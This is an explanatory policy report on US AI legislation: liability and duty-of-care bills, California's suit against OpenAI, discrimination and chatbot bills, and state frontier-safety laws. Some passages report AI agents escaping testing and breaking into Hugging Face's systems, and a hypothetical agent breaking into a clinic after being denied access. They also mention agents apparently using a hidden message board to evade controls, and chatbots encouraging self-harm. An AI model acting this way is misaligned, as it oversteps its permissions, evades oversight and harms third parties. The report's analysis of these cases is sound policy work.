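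The sponsors' November announcement did not mention open weights. Maloy said companies should "show they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use. This principle would allow open release in some cases, but it would be harder to satisfy for a model that its developer could never recall.

### The 18-month wait

If the draft became law on March 1, 2027, the 18-month wait for most of its measures would end around September 1, 2028. At their current rate, METR's time horizons would double five times in those 18 months, so a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 860 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, but standards written for today's models could be out of date before anyone had to follow them.

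Hashim and colleagues noted that some forecasters expect recursive self-improvement as early as the summer of 2027. Mowshowitz thinks calling for a federal bill to deal with the problem is no longer credible, which is one reason he supports SB 27. The bill's limits on research would begin on April 1, 2027.

The government does need time to hire evaluators, write standards and take public comments. When the sponsors released their outline, before the draft, Beyer said Congress had to act swiftly but also "get it right." He asked for further feedback, and the bill has not yet been introduced, so the sponsors could still shorten the wait.

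They could also set different dates for different duties. Companies could start keeping records, limiting outgoing data and staffing a shutdown desk within 90 days, because none of these requires new science. Limits on the growth of capabilities could come later, once CAISI had measured several generations of models.

Embedded evaluators should probably also start early. The commerce secretary would almost immediately have the power to halt a model, but if the evaluators had to wait 18 months, the secretary would have few people inside the companies to report that a halt was necessary.

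## Bills that rely on duties of care and liability

The SAFE AI Act would combine government standards with liability for harm to third parties. Other proposals rely mainly on liability. They would require developers to take reasonable care and leave judges and juries to decide whether they did, usually after someone has been hurt. Under these proposals, Congress would not have to write a safety test into the law. If a model shut down a hospital's computers, for example, a court would look at what the developer knew, what it checked and what a careful company would have done.

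American courts already deal with most accidents this way. No statute lists everything a careful driver does in fog, but a jury can still decide that someone was driving too fast for the conditions. Juries know very little about training AI models, though, compared with driving.

### The Senate negotiators' draft

In September 2026, Senators Thune, Ted Cruz (the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were negotiating a federal duty of care for AI developers. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that companies with the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government would be able to block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. Rozen's sources were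 Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Stan noted that the negotiators had not published a text.

The wording of the duty would make a large difference. A company might satisfy a duty to design with the goal of preventing catastrophes by producing minutes of meetings about that goal. If the duty were to take reasonable steps, a court could consider whether the company's steps were good enough.

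A second Reuters story, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), described a duty of the stricter kind. Under it, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. The secretary could enforce the duty before any harm occurred, but would have to decide which steps were reasonable without an accident to learn from. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable.

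The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as the use of a model to design biological weapons. If this ban covered ordinary negligence law, and only the commerce secretary could enforce the federal duty, the victims of an attack might have been unable to sue. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, by contrast, would have left state laws of general applicability in place, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Such laws normally include negligence law.

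The talks had not produced a bill by early December. Cantwell wanted the national laboratories to test the most powerful models, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a dispute over how far the legislation should go. Trump said the government's existing powers were adequate. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29.

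### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers much as they sue the makers of faulty products. Its sponsors are Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office, Durbin argued that the threat of lawsuits would force companies to design their products with safety in mind.

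The bill has no computing threshold. It covers software that makes predictions or recommendations by almost any computational method, so it would apply to a spam filter as well as a frontier model. A claimant could sue a developer on any of four grounds, but would have to prove that the alleged problem caused the harm.

| Ground | What the claimant would have to prove |
|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer did not take reasonable care, and a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk |
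| Failure to warn | The developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it, and a reasonable warning would have reduced it |
| Broken promise | The product did not match a factual claim the developer made about it |
| Dangerous defect | The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it |

Under the bill, a product's design includes its training, its testing and any unexpected skills it develops. A claimant could therefore argue that skipping a test was a careless design decision.

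Claimants can more easily meet the requirement to identify an alternative design when the missing safeguard is outside the model. An expert can show that a firewall would have blocked a connection. To show that different training data would have made a frontier model behave better, the expert might have to train another model, which could cost more than $100 million. The claimant would not need an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable." A court could also infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Courts draw that inference about exploding bottles because people know how bottles fail, but people have much less experience with how AI agents fail.

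The developer would be strictly liable on the last ground, meaning it would have to pay even if it had taken "all possible care." But the bill does not explain what makes an AI system defective for this purpose. Every model makes some mistakes, so a court would have to decide how many are too many and would need a reliable way to measure them.

Liability for failure to warn depends on what the developer should have foreseen given the scientific knowledge of the time, so a developer could not escape it by refusing to look for a risk that competent testers would have found. But the developer could list every danger it could think of, as an IVO might, and argue that it had warned about everything. The bill requires warnings that an ordinary user can understand, which might defeat that tactic. Even a clear warning does little for people who never use the product, such as the neighbors of a chemical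 plant that an AI agent attacks.

Promises are the easiest of the four to enforce. If a company advertises that its agent never exceeds the permissions a customer gives it, and the agent exceeds them, a court can decide the claim without a general standard of safety. But companies can avoid this kind of claim by promising less.

Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general could sue. They would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, and developers could not use contracts to take away these rights. The bill does not list companies among those who may sue, although it elsewhere defines a claimant to include corporations, so Hugging Face might have been unable to sue OpenAI under it. The bill also judges a product's design as of the time it was sold or distributed, and OpenAI had not released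 the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face.

The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a law firm's summary, warned that this could raise questions of fairness and due process. The bill has not left the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*. Durbin is retiring, so Hawley would need a new Democratic partner to reintroduce it as a bipartisan bill in January.

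### The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included a duty of care in her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a broad proposal for a national AI framework. Under her December 2025 outline, developers would have to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users when they design, develop and operate AI platforms. The outline also lists the AI LEAD Act's four grounds for suing a developer.

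A duty to users suits chatbots, because the people they harm are often their users. It suits catastrophic risks poorly. If someone asks a model for help with a pathogen, the people who catch the disease probably are not users of that model. Hugging Face was not using the models that broke into its systems either. To protect such victims, Congress would have to extend the duty to anyone a developer could foreseeably harm.

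### A negligence claim step by step

A hypothetical company, Birch, sells an AI agent to businesses. An accounting firm tells the agent to collect payment records from a clinic. When the clinic's system denies it access, the agent breaks in and accidentally corrupts the patient records. That night, a doctor cannot see that a patient is allergic to penicillin and gives it to her. The patient spends two weeks in intensive care. She sues Birch for negligence and must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

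Birch would say it owed no duty to a stranger who had never used its product. Courts have been narrowing that defense for more than a century. In MacPherson v. Buick (1916), New York's highest court held that a carmaker owed a duty to a driver who had bought the car from a dealer, and later decisions in many states protected bystanders too. Birch might still argue that it cannot owe a duty to everyone with an internet connection. A federal duty of care could settle in advance whether it does.

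To prove breach, the patient must show that Birch was careless. Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a runaway barge. Failing to take a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose Birch could have spent $2 million a year to block its agents from any system that refused them access. Suppose also that systems refuse its agents 100,000 times a year and that a break-in does $100,000 in damage on average. The safeguard is worth its cost if it prevents more than 20 break-ins a year, which is more than one for every 5,000 refusals.

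Before release, Birch ran 500 trials in which a system refused the agent access, and the agent never broke in. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with any break-in rate up to 3 in 500, or anywhere from zero to 600 break-ins a year. Birch would have needed about 15,000 trials without a break-in to be 95% confident that the safeguard wasn't worth buying.

A jury would be unlikely to do this arithmetic. It would probably consider whether the safeguard was simple, whether competitors used it and whether anyone at Birch had seen the agent do something similar. If competitors did not use the safeguard either, that would help Birch but would not necessarily protect it from liability. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not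 supply them.

Proving causation raises the testing problem again. Suppose experts later find that the agent breaks in after 1 in 2,000 refusals, and the patient argues that Birch should have run more trials. If a careful developer would have run 1,000, her argument fails, because the extra 500 would have had only a 22% chance of exposing the problem and so probably made no difference. She could win if a careful developer would have run 3,000, which raises the chance to 71%. The outcome may therefore depend on how many trials a reasonable developer would run, and no accepted standard sets that number. Her lawyers would do better to focus on the missing safeguard, which would have stopped the break-in whatever the tests found.

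Birch could also argue that nobody could have foreseen an allergic reaction from a bookkeeping task, and that the clinic should have kept backups. But courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a jury could divide the blame between Birch and the clinic. The foreseeability argument would have been stronger in 2024 than after July 2026, when the Hugging Face break-in showed the industry that agents might attack outside systems to complete a task.

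The patient's injuries clearly count as damage, but the clinic might struggle to recover the income it lost while its records were unusable, because many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. The AI LEAD Act would count financial injury as harm, but if only individuals can sue, that would not help a clinic organized as a company.

Causation would be much harder to prove after a biological attack. The attacker might have used textbooks and several AI models, and the victims would have to show that one company's model made the difference.

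### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." It alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. It does not claim negligence, but a court will have to consider much of the same evidence about what OpenAI knew as it would in a negligence case. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous.

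Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, without their usual safeguards. Testing without safeguards proves little on its own, since capability tests often require it. A stronger allegation is that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. The company has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If records show that staff saw those signs and carried on, the state could prove, without any scientific test of the models' safety, that the attack was foreseeable.

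OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Escapes before July would help to show that OpenAI should have expected the attack, while later ones would mainly support the state's request for changes now. The undisclosed incidents also support the separate claim that OpenAI misled the public, which the state can try to prove by comparing the company's statements with its records.

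OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That could persuade a judge that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors. But if every laboratory knew of the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. The company also told CNBC that it had strengthened its safeguards since July (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). California's evidence rules generally bar the use of later improvements to prove earlier fault, so that companies aren't afraid to fix problems.

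The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation, which could produce a far larger total. The state is also seeking court orders, which could matter more than the money because they could require OpenAI to change how it tests models.

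Florida's attorney general pleaded negligence and strict liability, among other claims, in a June suit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case may give courts an earlier chance to decide how those doctrines apply to an AI model.

### Harms too large to pay for

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss to society is $2 billion a year, but the company can lose only $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million a year. If its managers considered only money, they would refuse to spend $50 million a year on a safeguard that eliminated the risk. Some catastrophes might also leave no working courts to award damages.

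The AI LEAD Act would partly address developer bankruptcy by letting claimants sue the deployer, the person or company that operates the system, for everything an insolvent developer would have owed. This might make deployers more careful about whose models they buy. It could also bankrupt a hospital that had no way to check the model, and the hospital couldn't pay for a $2 trillion catastrophe either.

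Compulsory insurance is a common reply. Since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, owners of American nuclear reactors have had to carry private insurance. If the damages from an accident exceed that coverage, all the owners now contribute to a shared fund, and together the two layers provide about $16 billion. An AI insurer could demand security checks and charge careless developers more, but it would still need to estimate the chance of a disaster. The two experts in the earlier example put it at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 a year. Covering a $16 billion loss would cost at least $160,000 a year under the first estimate and at least $160 million a year under the second.

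The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. Courts would add punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the harm it did, in smaller cases that revealed the same danger. If one $2 trillion catastrophe was likely for about every 10,000 smaller incidents, the developer would pay roughly an extra $200 million per incident. But nobody knows the real ratio. The Supreme Court also held in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. For a patient awarded $1 million in compensation, that would normally limit the extra payment to about $9 million.

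Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide what a reasonable developer would have tested. Birch would have to pay for the break-in however careful it had been, so it would have a reason to look for dangers that no standard covers. A clear rule, such as liability for any unauthorized intrusion by a company's agent, would be easier to apply than the AI LEAD Act's rule on defects. But victims would still have to prove causation, and strict liability would not increase what a bankrupt company can pay.

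In Florida's suit, the state's Attorney General wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, which suggests another way to influence the people who make the decisions. An executive's savings would cover very little of the damage from a catastrophe, but the threat of losing them might affect a release decision more than the threat of losses to shareholders does.

### Safe harbors

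A safe harbor protects a company from some or all liability if it follows a particular standard. Developers like the certainty, and lawmakers can use the protection to reward good practice without requiring it. Ohio's 2018 data breach law, for example, gives a company a defense against certain lawsuits if its security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a federal safe harbor in the RISE Act of 2025. It would protect AI developers from many claims over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make while using the developers' systems. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing the model, its performance and its limitations, and keep them up to date. A court could easily check whether a developer had done this, but the developer of a poorly tested model could still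 qualify by describing the testing honestly.

A safe harbor that depended on actual safety would need the standard that nobody has written. In the invented case, Congress might protect any developer that had run 500 trials of its agent without a break-in. Birch would qualify and the patient would lose, even though Birch's agent breaks in after 1 in 2,000 refusals. If the law required 15,000 trials, an agent with that fault would almost certainly fail, but the law would not cover dangers the trials didn't test for. Companies would also have less reason to test beyond the legal minimum, since an extra trial might reveal a fault they would have to fix.

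Under the AI LEAD Act, a product that broke an applicable federal safety rule would count as defective with respect to the risk the rule was meant to reduce. Compliance would not be a full safe harbor, because a court could consider it and still find the product defective. Birch could show the jury its 500 clean trials, and the patient could argue that 500 weren't enough.

Congress could also limit a safe harbor to precautions that inspectors know how to check. A developer that isolated its test environment as a federal standard required would then be protected from claims that it should have done more to isolate it. It could still be liable if its staff ignored an alarm.

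## Bills on discrimination and chatbots

Other federal AI bills deal with harms that happen often enough to count, such as a hiring program that favors men or a chatbot that sends sexual messages to a child. An agency can review thousands of past decisions or conversations to measure how common these harms are, but it has no record of AI catastrophes to study. Congress still has to choose which measure of harm to use, and some duties in the chatbot bills depend on tests that don't work well yet.

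### Two bills on automated decisions

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would make companies study how their automated systems affect people. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced it in June 2025, and Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version that September. According to PolicySoup's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), the House version covers systems that affect decisions in areas such as education, employment, health care, housing, finance and legal services.

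The Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, write the detailed rules. A company would have to assess a system before and after putting it into use, and compare the results or explain why it couldn't. It would also have to evaluate whether the system performed differently across races, sexes, ages and other groups. It would send the FTC a summary before the system went into use and another every year. The company could use an independent auditor as one way of consulting outsiders, but wouldn't have to.

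The bill sets no pass mark. A company that found a likely serious harm would have to try to reduce it, but could leave the harm in place if it documented why. Many of the duties apply only "to the extent possible," so a company could say it lacked the demographic data to compare groups. An inspector could easily prove a report was missing but would struggle to prove a company hadn't tried hard enough. Both the FTC and state attorneys general could sue, according to Congress.wiki's page on the bill (2025).

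The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that. If the Senate version became law in March 2027, companies might not have to comply until March 2031.

Clarke's other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), covers many of the same decisions, along with policing, immigration, elections and government benefits. It would forbid companies to sell or use an algorithm that denies people equal opportunities by contributing to a disparate impact, which it defines as an unjustified difference in effect on people with a protected characteristic. To justify a difference, a company would have to show that the practice was necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose. The justification would fail if another practice could serve that purpose with a smaller difference.

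Before release, a developer would have to consider whether the algorithm could plausibly cause harm. If so, the developer would have to hire an independent auditor who had not worked on the algorithm and had no financial interest in the company beyond the fee. If not, it would send the FTC a written explanation. A developer could avoid an audit by underestimating the risk, but the FTC could challenge its explanation.

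According to *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, the bill would then require annual assessments and let the FTC, the states and private individuals enforce the law. Individuals' right to sue would matter most under an administration that did not want to bring such cases.

Republican votes will be hard to find for either bill. All 31 sponsors of the House Algorithmic Accountability Act, which has not left committee, are Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025).

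### The four-fifths rule

Employment law already has a simple test for differences between groups. Suppose a program screens résumés from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and passes 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, and their ratio is:

0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies adopted in 1978. An inspector could apply it to the hiring program in an afternoon without knowing how the program works.

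The rule has exceptions because the ratio can mislead. One exception in the text published by the EEOC (2024) covers differences that are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant. If the program had screened only 100 men and 100 women and treated both groups alike, a gap of nine percentage points or more would still arise by chance about 14% of the time. With 1,000 of each, it would arise less than once in 100,000 times.

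The agencies can also act on a ratio above 0.80 if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. A program that passed 98% of men and 80% of women would have a ratio of 0.82, even though it rejected women ten times as often as men.

The result also depends on which stage of hiring the agency measures. If the employer interviews everyone who passes the screening and hires 30 men and 30 women, the overall ratio is 1.0, and under the guidelines the agencies would usually not examine the screening program separately. But in Connecticut v. Teal (1982), the Supreme Court let applicants sue over a single discriminatory stage even though the final numbers were balanced.

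A low ratio does not by itself prove a violation. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law against job discrimination, the employer can defend the program by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can then win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative that would affect the group less.

The guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, though it acknowledged that they were still in effect. It argued that they push employers to make decisions based on race to avoid liability. It cited Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had unlawfully discriminated by discarding the results of a promotion exam because white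 firefighters had done better than others.

That objection points to a weakness of any enforceable ratio. The employer in the example could reach 0.80 by passing 30 more women, even if the program got no better at judging applicants.

The EEOC planned to finalize its rescission of the guidelines in November, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC had apparently not published a final version by early December. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules.

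Rescinding the guidelines would not change Title VII. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, as the National Law Review pointed out, and courts might still find the guidelines persuasive. But employers would lose an officially approved way to defend their hiring tests.

The AI Civil Rights Act conflicts with the Office of Legal Counsel's view on several points. The office thinks an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, while the bill would require the practice to be necessary. The office would also make plaintiffs identify the specific practice that caused a difference, but the bill would treat a whole algorithm as one practice unless the company proved that its parts were separable. That would help plaintiffs greatly, because even the developer may not know which of a program's thousands of inputs produced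 the difference.

### Why a score cannot be fair by every measure

The four-fifths rule compares how often a system selects people across groups, but does not measure whether its decisions were correct. Other measures account for accuracy, but they can give conflicting results.

In 2016, the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scored criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The program's maker replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. Both claims could be true. That year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that a risk score cannot in general satisfy both ideas of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates. Alexandra Chouldechova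 independently proved a closely related result.

For example, a hypothetical lender uses a program that scores each applicant's chance of defaulting on a loan as either 60% or 10%. The scores are equally calibrated, so exactly 60% of the high scorers and 10% of the low scorers in each group would default. The lender rejects all the high scorers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
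| Applicants who would default | 400 | 200 |
| Applicants with the high score | 600 | 200 |
| Reliable borrowers the lender rejects | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Defaulters the lender accepts | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Approval rate | 40% | 80% |

A reliable borrower in Group A is four times as likely to be rejected as one in Group B, although a given score means the same thing for both groups. Group A's approval rate is also only half of Group B's.

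A better calibrated score would not solve the problem. Let p be the share of a group that would default, a the average score of its defaulters and b the average score of its reliable borrowers. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score must equal p:

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

Rearranging gives:

b / (1 − a) = p / (1 − p)

For scores, equal error rates mean that a and b are the same in both groups, so the left side must be the same too. But the right side is 2/3 for Group A and 1/4 for Group B. With these values, the equation can hold for both groups only if a is 1 and b is 0, which means the program predicts every outcome perfectly. If the groups had the same default rate, there would be no conflict.

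An auditor could report all of these figures accurately and still not know whether the lender had broken the law. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would require a company to describe its method for comparing groups, but the Senate text does not name a measure, so a company might choose the most flattering one unless the FTC's rules prevented it. The AI Civil Rights Act refers to a "differential effect," and courts would have to decide which differences count. Congress could settle this by naming a measure for each kind of decision, such as error rates for bail, because a mistake there can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended.

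Some of the data would also be missing. A real lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it could only estimate the 240 in the table. Federal rules also generally bar lenders from asking about race, except in mortgage lending. For such cases, the U.S. Senate's text mentions proxies such as ZIP codes, which can put many people in the wrong group.

### The GUARD Act and the CHAT Act

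The Future of Privacy Forum counted five major chatbot proposals in Congress when it analyzed the Great American AI Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, on April 30, 2026, as Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

The bill would ban AI companions (chatbots that simulate friendship or other emotional relationships) for anyone under 18. It would require all chatbots to verify users' ages, according to Medill (2026), a news service of Northwestern University's journalism school. Chatbots would also have to tell users that they are not human and, as Senator Blumenthal's office noted, that they lack professional credentials. The version introduced in October 2025 would require the disclosure that they are not human at the start of each conversation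 and every 30 minutes after that.

Companies could face criminal penalties if their chatbots solicited sexual content from minors or encouraged them to harm themselves. The bill as introduced required proof that the company knew of the danger or recklessly disregarded it, and capped the fine at $100,000 per offense. The committee's version may set a higher cap.

Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced the CHAT Act in September 2025. The bill relies more on parents. It would let minors use companion chatbots with a parent's consent but block sexually explicit conversations. Companies would have to verify ages, remind users at least every hour that they are not talking to a human, and watch for signs of suicidal thoughts. If a minor showed such signs, the company would have to tell the parent immediately. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the bill, and FTC penalties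 can exceed $50,000 per violation. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

An inspector could check several of these duties with a test account and a clock.

| Duty | How an inspector could check it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Verify every user's age | Try to open accounts without proof of age | How many minors get past the check |
| Disclose that the chatbot is not human | Start a conversation and time the reminders | Whether users take any notice |
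| Get a parent's consent | Compare minors' accounts with consent records | Whether the "parent" is an older friend |
| Keep minors off AI companions | Use a minor's account to look for companion products | Whether a general chatbot counts as a companion |
| Block sexual content | Try many requests from a minor's account | Whether some untested request works |
| Avoid encouraging self-harm | Hold long simulated conversations | How the chatbot treats a real person in crisis |

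Age checks also affect adults, who might have to show identification before using a chatbot. Civil liberties and privacy groups have called the GUARD Act's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. A company could argue that a similar rule for general chatbots restricts far more lawful speech. The wider fight over preemption includes whether a federal law would override stricter state protections for minors.

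### Self-harm in long conversations

The duties on self-harm raise the testing problem again. Suppose each reply from a chatbot to a distressed teenager has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of encouraging self-harm. A test conversation with five replies would have about a 0.05% chance of revealing the problem, while a conversation with 300 replies would have about a 3% chance of including at least one harmful reply.

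A chatbot's replies are probably not independent, because each one depends on everything earlier in the conversation, including the chatbot's own mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Multiplying the failure rate from short tests could therefore badly underestimate the danger of long conversations.

By the rule of three, a tester would need about 3,000 long conversations without a failure to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 go wrong. At 300 replies per conversation, that is 900,000 replies. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might be too high. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each of them had one long conversation a week, that rate would mean more than 1,000 harmful conversations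 every week.

Testers cannot ethically use suicidal teenagers as subjects, so they have to rely on actors or other AI models, and a chatbot might detect the simulation. Graders might also disagree about what counts as encouragement, for example when a chatbot helps a teenager improve the wording of a farewell letter but never directly suggests suicide.

The CHAT Act's alerts to parents would be easier to test, but many might be false. Suppose 0.15% of a million minors show suicidal thoughts in a given week, and a monitoring system flags 90% of them and 1% of the others. It would send 1,350 correct alerts and almost 10,000 false ones. Reducing false alarms would usually mean missing more of the minors in danger, and the bill does not specify how to balance the two.

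Prosecutors enforcing the GUARD Act might not need to know how often a chatbot encourages self-harm if the company's records showed that employees had read dangerous conversations and changed nothing. Regulators could measure the frequency better by sampling real conversations instead of simulated ones, but they would then be reading children's very private messages.

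## State safety laws and the fight over federal preemption

Some federal AI bills would preempt state safety laws, meaning that states could no longer enforce them. Congress has this power because the Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Preemption could block the only American statutes that now require frontier developers to plan for catastrophic risk, because all of them are state laws.

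### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors and build in a way to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he asked for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. A group of experts then wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

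The legislature adopted much of that advice in SB 53, which came into force on January 1, 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the office about critical safety incidents. The law does not require any particular test or set a maximum level of risk.

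New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could hardly have proved such a risk before an accident. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's. Illinois's SB 315, which passed in spring 2026, is similar but adds outside audits. The table draws partly on the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the three.

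| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, under the state's usual rule for spring bills |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership filings with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
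| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million per repeat violation | $3 million per repeat violation |

A company could comply with all three laws using mostly the same documents, as long as it reported incidents within 72 hours and hired an auditor for Illinois.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has made companies publish safety frameworks, but it cannot ensure that the frameworks are good. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which complies with a bare document that describes its practices in general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update its key definitions by regulation, but in the final version a state department can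 only recommend changes to the legislature.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. To win in court, the state might therefore have had to prove what the model could do, even though SB 53 creates only process duties.

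Nobody routinely checks whether companies do what they promise in their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53's incident rules also have a large gap, because they treat a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that this provision did not require a report. Another provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. It might apply to agents that used a hidden message board, but the state would have to show that their behavior materially increased catastrophic risk.

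When California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in, he sought $2,500 per violation under the state's much older Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, but he would have to show that the company broke one of the specific duties that law imposes.

The Carnegie Endowment's November report, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, is a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. They treat some basic questions as still open, including which companies such policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should decide which incident reports are urgent. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They still consider the law a critical first step because it generates evidence for later policy. Little of that evidence is public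 so far, but the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymized yearly summaries of incidents in 2027.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

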